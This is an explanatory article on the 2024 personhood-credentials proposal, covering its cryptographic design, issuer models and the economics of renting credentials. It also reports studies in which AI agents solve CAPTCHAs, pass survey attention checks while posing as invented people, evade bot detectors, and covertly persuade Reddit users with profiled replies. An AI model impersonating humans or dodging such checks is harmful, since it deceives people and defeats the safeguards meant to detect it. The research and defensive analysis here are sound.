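# The 2024 personhood credentials proposal: proving you are human online without saying who you are

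## The paper and its argument that bot detection is failing

A personhood credential is a digital credential showing that its issuer, such as a government, company or nonprofit, believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. The holder can show it to a website without revealing a name, birth date or anything else. The proposal comes from *Personhood Credentials*, a preprint that 32 authors posted on 15 August 2024 and last revised in January 2025. Steven Adler and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI and Shrey Jain of Microsoft led the work. Their co-authors came from Harvard, Oxford, MIT and other universities, from firms that build digital identity software, from a16z crypto (the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz) and from the Mina Foundation, which supports a blockchain.

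Some of those organisations sell or invest in this kind of technology, so the paper's disclaimers matter. Adler and colleagues write that nobody should take the text as the full view of any co-author or employer, or as a case for or against any particular system. They specifically say they do not endorse World ID, which was developed by a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. They agree on a definition and on why the issue is urgent, but acknowledge that they disagree about design. Some would have issuers rely on government documents, others on biometrics or on people vouching for one another, and they differ on whether a good system should enrol the whole world or a single region.

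The problem is older than modern AI. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many people to gain influence or evade limits. A sockpuppet is an account presented as a person who does not exist. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received nearly 18 million fake public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, and the software behind them was far cruder than today's language models.

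Cryptographers had been working on part of the answer since the early 1980s, when David Chaum began to describe how people could deal with organisations under pseudonyms that the organisations could not link to each other. His best-known account of the idea is *Security without Identification*, from 1985. The idea led to the anonymous credential, which lets a person prove one statement about themselves, such as being over 18, without disclosing anything else.

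A blockchain that anyone may join has no membership list, so whoever opens the most accounts could outvote everyone else. To prevent this, existing blockchains tie influence to computing power or to money put at stake. In 2017 Maria Borge and colleagues suggested tying it to human beings instead, and called the method proof of personhood. Adler and colleagues combined this idea with anonymous credentials to propose a credential that shows only that its holder is a person. They avoided the term "proof of personhood" because systems with that name often have narrower purposes, such as distributing a cryptocurrency, and often try to keep a single global register.

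### Two trends and five defences

Adler and colleagues think two trends in AI make online deception, an old problem, urgent. They call the first indistinguishability. AI systems write text that expresses human-sounding experiences and opinions, and they produce faces, voices and live video of people who may not exist. They also browse sites, make plans and solve the puzzles meant to stop bots. The second trend is scalability. Each level of AI capability gets cheaper over time, and developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company watching for misuse. A swindler can now use AI to run fake profiles instead of paying a room full of people to do it.

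The authors also expected that systems which look for unusual behaviour on a website would catch AI agents at first, but that agents might eventually learn to imitate real users' behavioural signals.

The authors sort existing defences into five kinds. One kind, behavioural filters, relies on things that machines do worse than people. The most familiar example is the CAPTCHA, with its distorted letters, while other filters track how a visitor's browser behaves. The authors object that machines keep getting closer to human performance, and that attackers could already get round the filters by having a bot forward its puzzle to a human solver, who is paid a fraction of a cent.

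Economic barriers, such as a subscription fee or a credit card check, make each fake account cost money. But they also keep out people with little money, and they don't stop fraud that earns enough to cover the fee. Virtual card numbers defeat many card checks.

A third group of tools is meant to detect AI-generated content, for instance through watermarking, in which the developer embeds a hidden signal in a model's output. Attackers can alter the output to remove the signal, and in some open-source models they can delete the watermarking code before running the model. The paper's better argument would hold even if detectors were perfect. It describes a large number of AI-run accounts that write nothing and only repost what real people have written, choosing posts that suit an agenda. A content detector would miss this because the deception lies in the number of accounts and in who picks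 the posts, not in the text itself.

In document and selfie checks, users hold up a driving licence or join a video call. Adler and colleagues argue that these checks collect far more information than the site needs, and that AI tools can now fabricate both the licence and the face. People also sell photographs of themselves holding their own passports.

The last category is identifiers: email addresses, phone numbers and hardware security keys. The paper's concern is scarcity, since one person can acquire many of each, and two identifiers therefore don't show that there are two people. The market for phone numbers mostly supports this. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) describes an index of vendors who sell text-message verifications for fake accounts. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost $0.26 on average in the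 United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. The researchers also tested the verifications. Those for fake American Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another, largely because platforms have learned to block virtual numbers but cannot easily tell a vendor's physical SIM from an ordinary customer's. Regulation can therefore make a fake account much more expensive, but even in Japan, where the price is nearly fifty times that in the United Kingdom, a verification costs less than five dollars.

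### What tests of AI agents found in 2025 and 2026

CAPTCHAs have weakened much as the authors expected. In May 2025 Yaxin Luo and colleagues published *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a test with 20 kinds of modern puzzle. People solved 93.3% of them, and every AI agent scored far lower. About a year later, Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight AI models on ten families of interactive CAPTCHA, with tasks such as typing distorted text, dragging sliders and clicking icons in order. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on a clean page. The two sets of puzzles differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but AI has clearly become better at solving CAPTCHAs.

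Song and colleagues then tightened the rules for eight of the families, accepting a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with actually working the puzzle. Opus dropped from 88% to 23.8% on those families, and the best agent under the new rule, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%. This is a real obstacle, but if a site allows retries, an agent that succeeds half the time or a little less will usually get through in two or three attempts. The test also ran in a simulator that leaves out much of what commercial bot detection does, and stronger models have come out since.

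How an agent moves through a page therefore reveals more than its answers do. Choudhary (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, found something similar with detectors that watch browsing sessions. A standard classifier, which must label each visitor either human or bot, mistook 39.1% of AI agents for humans. When Choudhary added a third label for AI agents, the classifier identified them without error in all 30 runs. But it had learned to recognize a side effect of the software that agents use to control a browser, which Choudhary says is not evidence of an agent's reasoning. A developer could presumably avoid detection by removing that side effect.

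Some developers would rather have agents identify themselves, and bot-detection firms have begun to support Web Bot Auth, a scheme in which automated visitors cryptographically sign their requests. But *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to fingerprint browsing agents, points out that some agents do not identify themselves, so a voluntary scheme misses them.

Online surveys supply the best measurements, because researchers pay strangers small sums to take them and need to know that the respondents are real people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an artificial respondent on OpenAI's o4-mini model. A prompt of about 500 words gave it an invented person's age, income, education and home state. It remembered its earlier answers, paused for as long as such a person might need to read, and typed one key at a time with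 plausible typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the questions that catch careless or automated respondents. When one item told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. The journal PNAS published the study and awarded it a Cozzarelli Prize (Dartmouth, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, 2026).

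This doesn't take an expensive model either. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) used three open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters, small enough to run on one machine with 20 gigabytes of graphics memory. The models completed 600 runs through a test survey in about three hours, and all three passed the attention checks in its text and image pages in every run. The survey was easy because the code of its pages specified what each field would accept, but many real surveys share that weakness. Cheap attacks with downloadable models are also what we would expect if the scalability argument is right.

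Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that passing a check is much easier than going undetected on a survey platform. Companies such as Prolific keep a lasting identity for each participant, examine devices and compare behaviour across many studies, and Westwood had not tested his agent against any of these measures. He had also withheld his code. PNAS rejected the reply. One of its authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company. The objection is still fair, and PNAS later published evidence that partly supports it.

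That evidence came in October 2026 from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on a range of AI agents. Only five tests proved useful. Of the others, some let nearly every agent through and some failed more than 16% of real people. The best of the five measured how fast and how evenly respondents typed, and whether text appeared with too few keystrokes. Another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read, and a third asked questions that a language model can answer but most people cannot. The researchers flagged any respondent who failed at least one of the five as a possible AI. This flagged 2.4% of the in-person respondents and all the commercial agents running on a simple prompt. An extended version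 of Westwood's prompt did no better at avoiding detection when the agents ran on their own.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the five tests to seven survey platforms. On Prolific, 6.0% of respondents failed, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the in-person group. The figure was 14.3% on Clickworker, 19.6% on Qualtrics's panel and 41.0% among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Other work also suggests that Prolific has relatively few bots. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Can Çelebi and colleagues found in March 2026 that 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check that only 17% of AI agents could pass.

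In the most telling part of Zhang's study, the tests caught all six agents that independent experts had built without seeing the survey. Another expert, who had full knowledge of the tests and could practise against them, built an agent that was never caught, although it did not attempt one of the five tests, Google's reCAPTCHA, for legal reasons. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, where people took about eight, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Zhang and colleagues find this loss reassuring, and for petty fraud they are right. But a campaign that wants to shift an opinion poll before an election does not need to profit from the survey payments. The reassurance also depends on the tests staying secret and on running costs staying the same, and Adler and colleagues expect those costs to fall.

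Detectors that use only the answers do worse. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) compares three uses of AI. Detection worked for answers that a model had written from scratch and partly worked for human answers that a model had revised, but it was near chance for agents that completed a survey as an invented person. The paper's own method, which combines four cues across all of a respondent's answers, raised the average score on such agents from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

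All these figures are less reliable because some apparent bots are people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman describes a global trade in which people abroad, often with little English, fill in surveys for money and are mistaken for bots. Real people also paste in chatbots' answers, and they would pass any test of personhood. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific, which advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", where 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question.

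Discussion forums don't run attention checks, and bots have passed as human more easily there. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who shifts it. The team's paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how a set of language models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model selected one, and a semi-automated account published it about 15 minutes later. For some posts, the software first guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. A researcher reviewed every comment before it was published.

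The team replied to 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that had not been deleted by the people who wrote them. Replies tailored to the poster won a delta 18% of the time, untailored ones 17%, and those from a model trained on the forum's past successes 9%. Ordinary users' comments won one 3% of the time. The comparison with ordinary users is rough, because more than half the posts dropped out, the human figure includes every hasty remark on the forum, and the machine's replies were each the best of 16 attempts. More important for detection, the team reports that over four months no user raised the concern that an AI might have written the comments. This was not a formal test of whether people can tell, since nobody had told the users to look and a human editor oversaw the accounts, but it does reflect how people ordinarily read a forum.

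The members had not consented to the experiment. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments, the researchers did not tell the moderators until 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators informed the public on 26 April. By then the accounts had posted 1,783 comments and collected 137 deltas, as The Decoder reported in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

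Based on this evidence, Adler and colleagues' 2024 forecast looks about right so far. They called filters too weak to rely on alone, but never useless. Software that tracks how agents type and click can still catch most of them, especially when their builders don't know which signals it tracks. Checks on what agents write or answer have largely stopped working.

The authors worry more about what institutions will do as they lose confidence in the filters. They fear that many sites that can no longer tell people from bots will ask for a passport or driving licence, ending the internet's long tolerance of anonymity. Each such demand puts another copy of someone's identity document in another company's files. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that a firm that checks IDs for TikTok, Uber and X had exposed users' driving licences. Governments may go further than companies. When the preprint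 appeared, China's Ministry of Public Security and its Cyberspace Administration had just proposed a national system to link people's online activity to their legal identities.

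## How the credentials would work, with or without a blockchain

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials as an alternative to these demands for identity documents. A system must meet two requirements to fit their definition.

Under the credential limit, an issuer aims to give each person at most one credential. When someone enrols, the issuer needs an effective way to check whether they already have one. The credential then either expires or requires its holder to re-authenticate periodically, so that a stolen or purchased credential does not work indefinitely.

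The other requirement, unlinkable pseudonymity, gives the holder a separate pseudonym at each service. The issuer stores as little information as possible linking a person to a particular credential. When the holder uses the credential, the service learns only that they have a valid one or, with their permission, that they have not used it there before. Neither issuers nor services can trace the holder from one service to another, even by pooling their data. Estonia's national ID card also relies on cryptography, but it shows which cardholder is signing a contract.

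### Keys, proofs and nullifiers

The paper leaves the choice of technology open and sketches one way to meet the requirements. Suppose Alice wants a credential. Her phone generates a private key, which is a long random number that stays on the phone, and computes a public key from it. This is easy to do, but nobody should be able to reverse it. The issuer checks that Alice is a real person whom it has not enrolled before, then adds one public key for her to its list of valid keys. If she enrolled with a passport, the issuer can mark the passport number as used without recording which key went with it.

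When a website asks for the credential, Alice gives it a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds a private key matching some public key on the list and reveals nothing else. If she showed her public key instead, every site would receive the same number and could use it to track her.

A protocol that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 shows how this is possible for a single key. Let x be Alice's private key and y = g^x her public key, in a number system where nobody can feasibly recover x from y. Alice picks a random number r and sends t = g^r. The website replies with a random challenge c, and she answers z = r + cx. The website then checks that g^z equals t times y^c. Someone who doesn't know x can prepare an answer to one value of c but not to two, because two correct answers for the same t would let them solve for x. The website learns nothing about x, because r masks it. Anyone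 could write a valid-looking record of the exchange without knowing x, by choosing c and z first and computing t from them.

Working backwards also lets Alice hide among the other people on the list. For each of their keys, she makes up a record using a challenge she chose in advance. For her own key, she answers honestly. The challenges must add up to the one the website sends, so she can choose all of them except the one for her own key. The website can tell that she knows one of the private keys, but not which one. This kind of proof gets longer as the list grows. For large lists, Adler and colleagues point to newer methods called zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs, which keep proofs short.

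So far the website knows that a member has arrived, but it cannot tell whether the same member came yesterday. For that, Alice also submits a nullifier:

N = H(secret, service name)

The secret is Alice's private key, and H is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input and which nobody can feasibly run backwards. The proof must also show that the nullifier, N, comes from the same private key that matches the list, because otherwise Alice could invent a new number on every visit.

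Suppose she joins a forum and a marketplace, then tries to open a second account on the forum. The nullifiers below are shortened for readability; real ones would have dozens of digits.

| Event | What the service sees | What the issuer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Alice enrols | Nothing | Her passport and one new public key |
| She joins the forum | A valid proof and the number 4821 | Nothing |
| She joins the marketplace | A valid proof and the number 9067 | Nothing |
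| She tries the forum again | A valid proof and 4821 once more, so the forum can refuse | Nothing |
| Everyone pools their records | 4821 and 9067, with nothing to connect them | A passport and a public key that match neither number |

The last row depends on nullifiers being computed from the private key, which the issuer never sees. A dishonest issuer could record which public key belongs to Alice, but it couldn't use that record to track her. If nullifiers were computed from public keys instead, the issuer could work out her nullifier at every service.

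A service can also allow more than one account per person. Adler and colleagues give the example of a website that lets each person have three unlinked accounts. One way to do this is to add a counter to the formula, so that Alice can produce at most three different nullifiers for that site.

The mathematics does not fully protect Alice's privacy. If the forum and the marketplace both asked for a nullifier under the same service name, they would get the same number and could link her accounts, so her phone has to check the name against the site she is visiting. Websites can also link her accounts by recognising her browser or matching the email address she gave them, and the paper acknowledges that the credentials do not stop this ordinary kind of tracking. Alice is also hidden among far fewer people if few enrol, or if an issuer can match the time a key joined the list with the time of a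 first visit.

### What happens when Alice loses her key

Suppose the forum bans Alice for fraud by blocking the number 4821. She tells the issuer that she has lost her phone and shows her passport again, and the issuer adds a new public key to the list. Her new private key gives her a new nullifier at every service, so the forum sees her as a newcomer and the old ban no longer applies to her. This example is inferred from the design. Adler and colleagues don't work through it, but they do warn that easy replacement could weaken the credential limit.

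The problem is worse if the issuer kept no record of which key was hers, because it then cannot remove the old one and Alice has two working credentials. The issuer could prevent this by storing the link between her passport and her public key, preferably encrypted. Adler and colleagues suggest that the benefits of such a record may outweigh the loss of privacy as long as the issuer cannot track how the credential is used. That seems right, since a public key alone does not reveal anyone's nullifiers, but the record makes Alice's privacy depend more heavily on the cryptography.

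However, storing the link does not reinstate the ban. Back-up codes or a hardware token could restore the original private key and its nullifiers. That would solve the problem for honest people, but someone who wants to escape a ban will claim to have lost the back-up too. The issuer can at least slow them down by rationing replacements or making people wait until the old credential would have expired.

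If Alice got a new private key each time she renewed an expiring credential, every renewal would clear her bans and allow her a second account everywhere. An issuer that wants bans to last should therefore let her keep her old key when she renews, after she proves that she still has it.

### Documents, biometrics and vouching

The cryptography does not establish that Alice is human. For that, the issuer needs a root of trust, which usually involves something that happened offline. Alice does not have to appear before the issuer in person, because a passport, for example, is evidence that its holder once went through an in-person process with a government.

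A document shows that some authority has recognised a person. An issuer that relies on documents can limit how many credentials each person gets only as well as that authority limits how many documents they get. Passports work better than library cards for this because it is harder to get several. The issuer also has to check that the document is genuine. Many passports contain a chip with data that the issuing state has cryptographically signed, and AI cannot fake this signature by generating a picture of a passport. But in the United States, people often prove their identity online by sending a photo or video of a card, which AI can fake. Private issuers can use government documents too, and developers have already shown how to turn an existing ID into a privacy-preserving credential. People without documents need another way to get a credential.

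Biometric systems measure an iris, palm or fingerprint and compare it with those of everyone already enrolled. This is the most direct test of whether an applicant is new, and nearly everyone has something to measure. But it depends on trustworthy scanners, and it is hard to prove that a proprietary device has no back door. Small error rates also add up. If one comparison in a billion wrongly finds a match, roughly one in ten new applicants to a system with 100 million members would look like a duplicate. A stricter matching rule would wrongly reject fewer people but let more real duplicates through. Many privacy groups object to biometric systems altogether, because the data is sensitive and nobody can replace an iris after a leak.

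Vouching relies on trusted members to confirm new ones. The first members might be verified through documents, biometrics or in-person gatherings. Friends and colleagues can confirm that someone exists, but they can't reliably confirm that the person has no other credential. Alice's colleagues and her climbing club, for example, could each vouch for her under a different name. Adler and colleagues suggest that the most fraud-resistant versions may add another check, such as biometrics, which removes some of the reason for choosing vouching.

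Of these, only biometrics tests directly for duplicates. But in a country where most residents have chipped passports or ID cards, documents look like the easier place to start, because the state has already done the difficult part and the issuer doesn't need to build a new biometric database.

### Why several issuers

If issuers gave each person unlimited credentials, they would need to check only that each applicant was a person. They would not have to keep track of past applicants, and no issuer would have much power. But a swindler could collect a thousand credentials and open an account with each.

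A single issuer that gave each person one credential would come closest to stopping people from holding several. But anyone who distrusted its methods or was refused a credential would have no alternative. Losing a key would also matter more, because nobody else could supply a replacement, and the issuer would have more reason to keep identifying records so that it could cancel the lost credential.

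Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each with a limit of one credential per person. If a service accepts credentials from three issuers, one person can open at most three accounts. They consider this acceptable because three accounts do far less damage than a hundred. A service can lower that limit by choosing issuers whose members rarely overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same ID card could also check privately whether an applicant has already used it with another issuer.

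The argument works only if every issuer that a service accepts enforces its limit on credentials per person. Accepting several issuers also weakens bans, because someone with three credentials has two left after the first ban. A service that accepts more issuers to include more people therefore gives up some protection against fake accounts, and the paper offers no formula for how many to accept.

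Multiple issuers would also need common formats, or each website would have to build a separate connection to each issuer. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that contributed to the paper, argues that existing standards for digital credentials suit this purpose. Its members include companies that build digital credential systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

### Who keeps the list

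Nothing in Alice's example requires a blockchain. The forum needs an accurate and current copy of the issuer's list. The issuer could publish the list on its own website with a digital signature, or a consortium of governments, companies and nonprofits could maintain it. Some designs need no list of members. In Idemix, an older anonymous credential system, the issuer signs each credential, and the holder proves in zero knowledge that they have a valid signature.

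A public ledger, with many independent parties holding the same record, prevents an issuer from quietly removing a key or rewriting the list's history. It also makes it harder to show different lists to different people. This helps protect privacy, because a dishonest issuer could otherwise give the forum a list containing only Alice's key, and her proof of membership would then identify her. Her phone can guard against this by checking that the forum uses the same list as everyone else. But an append-only public log, like the ones browsers use to catch fraudulent website certificates, would allow the same check without a cryptocurrency or blockchain.

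A ledger cannot show that someone is human, because a thousand keys that an issuer invented look the same as the keys of a thousand people. Observers might become suspicious if an issuer listed more keys than its country has residents, but they would not notice a few thousand extra. The only protection against this is scrutiny of how the issuer enrols people. Permanence is also a problem, since Adler and colleagues suggest that people might have a right to have their data deleted from a system, which is very hard to do on a public blockchain.

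Very different institutions run the existing credential systems. The government of British Columbia issues a Person Credential, which the paper cites as similar to its proposal. The province can draw on its own official records and has no cryptocurrency to promote. World, Idena and Proof of Humanity are blockchain projects, each with an associated currency. World scans irises with a device called the Orb. Idena has its members solve puzzles at the same time, so that one person can't easily take the test twice. Proof of Humanity requires a video and a vouch from an existing member.

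World is the largest of the three in the counts Adler and colleagues collected, with 6 million signups by July 2024. Proof of Humanity had roughly 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena had several thousand in April of that year. Those counts are old, but the gap is so wide that a ledger clearly does not bring in members by itself. Adler and colleagues leave open whether any of the three meets their two requirements. Idena's puzzles look especially vulnerable now that AI agents solve most CAPTCHAs.

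### Whether AI can break the cryptography

The 2024 proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or get past state-of-the-art cryptography. According to the paper, cryptography depends on hard mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, and neither people nor AI then had efficient ways to solve some of them. During 2026, AI became much better at finding efficient ways to solve such problems.

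In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made it easier to forge signatures and factor keys in 1024-bit RSA (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026). RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring, so this result bears directly on the proposal's own example. But 1024-bit keys are a legacy size that nobody would choose for a new credential, and keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, so this finding alone does little to weaken the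 premise.

A more serious development came in the following weeks, when Anthropic found a new attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several standards designed to resist quantum computers. Outside cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a large quantum computer and, against the current standards, vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. The reviewers were concerned because making the keys larger would add less security than cryptographers had believed.

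On 2 December, the US National Security Agency and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the schemes. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, and they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. NIST (2026) remains confident in those standards and wants organisations to adopt them faster.

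The NSA has told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several other cryptographic methods, including some that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The NSA does not say in its guidance that anyone has broken them. Still, a credential system that keeps its list on a blockchain may have to replace the blockchain's cryptography as well as its own.

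The premise now holds only in a weaker form. AI has not broken the best current schemes, but designers should expect to replace some of them. For personhood credentials, forgery would be the easier problem to fix. If attackers could compute private keys from public ones, they could use other people's credentials until the issuer cancelled the list and re-enrolled everyone under a new scheme.

Lost privacy would be permanent. Anyone with the private keys could compute each member's nullifier at every service and match the results with stored records. If the issuer had also kept names beside the public keys, it could reconstruct what Alice did under every pseudonym since she enrolled. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. They could collect key lists and nullifiers in the same way, and a public blockchain would preserve the key lists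 for them.

Designers can reduce this risk by listing a hash of each secret instead of a public key, and by using zk-STARKs, which rely on hash functions rather than factoring or similar problems. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems so that operators can replace any one of them quickly. But if replacing a scheme means members need new private keys, all their nullifiers change at once and every ban lapses, unless the new system makes them prove which old nullifiers were theirs.

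## Would the credentials reduce bots and fake accounts in practice?

Even if the cryptography holds and every issuer is honest, a personhood credential shows only that a real person once passed an issuer's check. Adler and colleagues argue that websites could use this to reduce sockpuppets, make bans last, and recognize AI agents that a real person has vouched for.

To reduce sockpuppets, a site would allow each credential only a few verified accounts. It could then label those accounts, show their posts to more people, or let users hide unverified accounts. The proposal aims to stop one person from posing as many, whether on social media or in a government's public consultation. It doesn't aim to remove all AI accounts, since many are harmless and openly labelled.

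At present, someone banned for abuse can change their internet address and open another account. With credentials, bans would last longer because the site could recognise a returning credential by its nullifier. The same check would let a company give each person one free trial, or let a ticket seller limit purchases by touts. But the site would still have to detect the abuse itself, partly with behavioural filters that AI agents are learning to get past.

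An AI agent could also carry proof that some credential holder stands behind it. If the agent caused harm and the holder failed to deal with it, the site could suspend the holder.

Adler and colleagues argue throughout that the credentials would limit the scale of deception. They accept that a swindler could still give an AI agent a verified dating profile and have it deceive people. But they argue that one profile will find fewer victims than thousands running at once, and that a false story spreads less well without many other accounts repeating it.

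The argument is convincing for schemes that need many accounts, but some don't. In the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, the AI accounts together posted only about 15 comments a day. One account could have posted that many, and any member of the team could have obtained a credential for it.

### Renting and selling credentials

Someone who needs more accounts than one person can open could pay other people to verify the extra ones. Van Deventer (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, raised this problem on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, the web standards body, four days after the preprint appeared. He called it a "PHC farm", by analogy with businesses where people solve CAPTCHAs for bots. The holders keep their credentials and pass checks for an AI on request, so nobody has to steal or forge anything.

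Adler and colleagues also expect such farms to appear wherever a service lets people use a credential without limit, and they concede that it is hard to stop people from transferring credentials. Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, a co-author, has since predicted in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* that "mule" accounts will emerge, with owners selling or renting access for short periods.

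"Personhood Credentials" argues mainly that credentials would limit fake accounts because they are scarce. If a service accepts k issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can open at most k accounts, so a buyer who wants A accounts needs at least A/k people. With three issuers, a buyer who wants 10,000 accounts needs at least 3,334 people, or 1,112 if the service allows three accounts per credential. The real number would be higher, because many people would have a credential from only one or two of the issuers.

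Bans increase the number of credentials a buyer needs to keep fake accounts running. If a buyer runs 10,000 accounts and replaces the tenth that the service bans each month, the buyer will have used 22,000 credentials after a year. At three credentials per person, that takes at least 7,334 people. This assumes that nobody can clear a ban by claiming to have lost their key.

The price of renting credentials determines whether any of this deters the buyer. Let w be the payment that persuades one person to rent out all their credentials. The buyer pays at least w/k per account, and profits only if the account earns more than that before the service bans it. The figures below are invented for illustration. They assume three issuers and ignore the buyer's other costs.

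| Payment to each person | Cost per account | Cost of 10,000 accounts | Spam account earning $2 | Scam account earning $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $1 | About $10,000 | Gains $1 | Gains $99 |
| $15 | $5 | About $50,000 | Loses $3 | Gains $95 |
| $150 | $50 | About $500,000 | Loses $48 | Gains $50 |
| $600 | $200 | About $2 million | Loses $198 | Loses $100 |

At $5 per account, a rented credential would cost about as much as a phone verification for a fake account in Japan. But a vendor of phone verifications can buy more SIM cards, while a buyer of rented credentials needs another person for every few extra accounts. The price per account should therefore rise as the buyer needs more accounts, and any of the 3,334 paid helpers might reveal the operation.

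Adler and colleagues argue that someone with only one credential gives up a lot by selling it. This is true of an outright sale, because the buyer could get the seller banned from sites the seller uses. Renting is less risky because a ban applies at only one service, so someone who never visits a particular forum loses nothing by verifying an account there for somebody else. In the system Adler and colleagues prefer, which has several issuers, someone with three credentials could also rent out two and keep the third.

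Unlinkable pseudonymity also protects people who rent out their verified accounts. If a forum discovers that an account is rented, neither the forum nor the issuer can trace it to the person who verified it. The forum can close the account, but neither can cancel the credential or take action against its owner. This looks like the weakest part of the paper's reply, and it follows directly from the privacy the credentials are meant to provide.

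Usage limits are another possible defence. Van Deventer asked whether a limit of perhaps two uses an hour and ten a day would help, and how anyone could enforce it. A site can count how often a credential is used there, but not elsewhere. In principle, each use could produce a fresh one-time number, with only ten valid numbers per credential per day, and all sites could check a shared list of used numbers. But if sites ask for a credential only at sign-up, each account takes only one use, so one person could still verify accounts at ten different sites every day. Each site's limit on accounts per credential does more to prevent fake accounts.

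If credentials expire every three months and a site regularly checks for a current one, anyone buying credentials to run fake accounts has to pay four times a year instead of once. At $5 each, 10,000 accounts would cost $200,000 a year instead of $50,000. Expiry is a good defence against thieves, who can't renew stolen credentials, but people who willingly sell theirs can renew and be paid again. Honest users have to renew just as often.

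Credentials would therefore probably end the cheapest spam on sites that require them. They would do much less against fraud that earns hundreds of dollars per account, or against a government that wants to influence an election and can easily afford $50,000.

### Humanity Protocol and World

The arithmetic also assumes that every issuer enforces its limit. An issuer's advertised total can be far higher than the number of people it has checked, as it was at Humanity Protocol, a blockchain project that uses palm scans to tell people apart. In June 2025, DL News reported in *Humanity Protocol token plummets as founder admits network could be up to 88% bots* that the project's founder, Terence Kwok, had said in a leaked conversation that it had created nine million "Human IDs" and that "quite a lot" of them were fake. He then confirmed to DL News that just under one million were verifiably human.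 DL News had first reported that 88% of users were bots, but corrected this because an unverified user may still be a person.

The problem was that anyone could create a Human ID without a palm scan, by linking a cryptocurrency wallet and social media accounts. They needed a scan only to unlock rewards such as free tokens. People hoping for those tokens used bots to create IDs in bulk. Under Adler and colleagues' definition, roughly eight million of the IDs were not personhood credentials, because the issuer had not yet checked who held them. But the project's website advertised more than six million Human IDs as evidence that it was "growing one human at a time". A service that accepted any Human ID as proof of a person would have had very little protection against bots.

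Kwok's later figures are somewhat better. According to The Block's *Humanity Protocol repositions toward enterprise AI after $36 million hack, founder says* (2026), about 10 million people have signed up and "a couple of million" hold completed credentials. The attackers got private keys through a developer's compromised laptop and used them to create and sell new tokens. Anyone who stole an issuer's signing keys could presumably create credentials in the same way. Kwok now plans to move the company from identity to AI products for businesses, so services that rely on a private issuer also need a plan for when it leaves the market.

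World, which scans irises, is larger. Biometric Update reported that it had 15 million users in November 2024, four months after World announced 6 million verified people. The 15 million probably includes people who use World's app but have never had their irises scanned.

World's list of business partners has since grown. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that the foundation raised the money in July 2026 to expand its credential, World ID, across Zoom, Tinder and the document-signing service Docusign. In October, World announced that Zoom and several financial companies, including Bain Capital and VanEck, were adopting its technology. Jeff John Roberts, writing in Andrew Nusca's newsletter *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026), describes a blue badge that appears beside verified people on a Zoom call.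 Companies can require the badge for sensitive calls only, and the financial firms will keep iris scanners in their offices to enrol staff.

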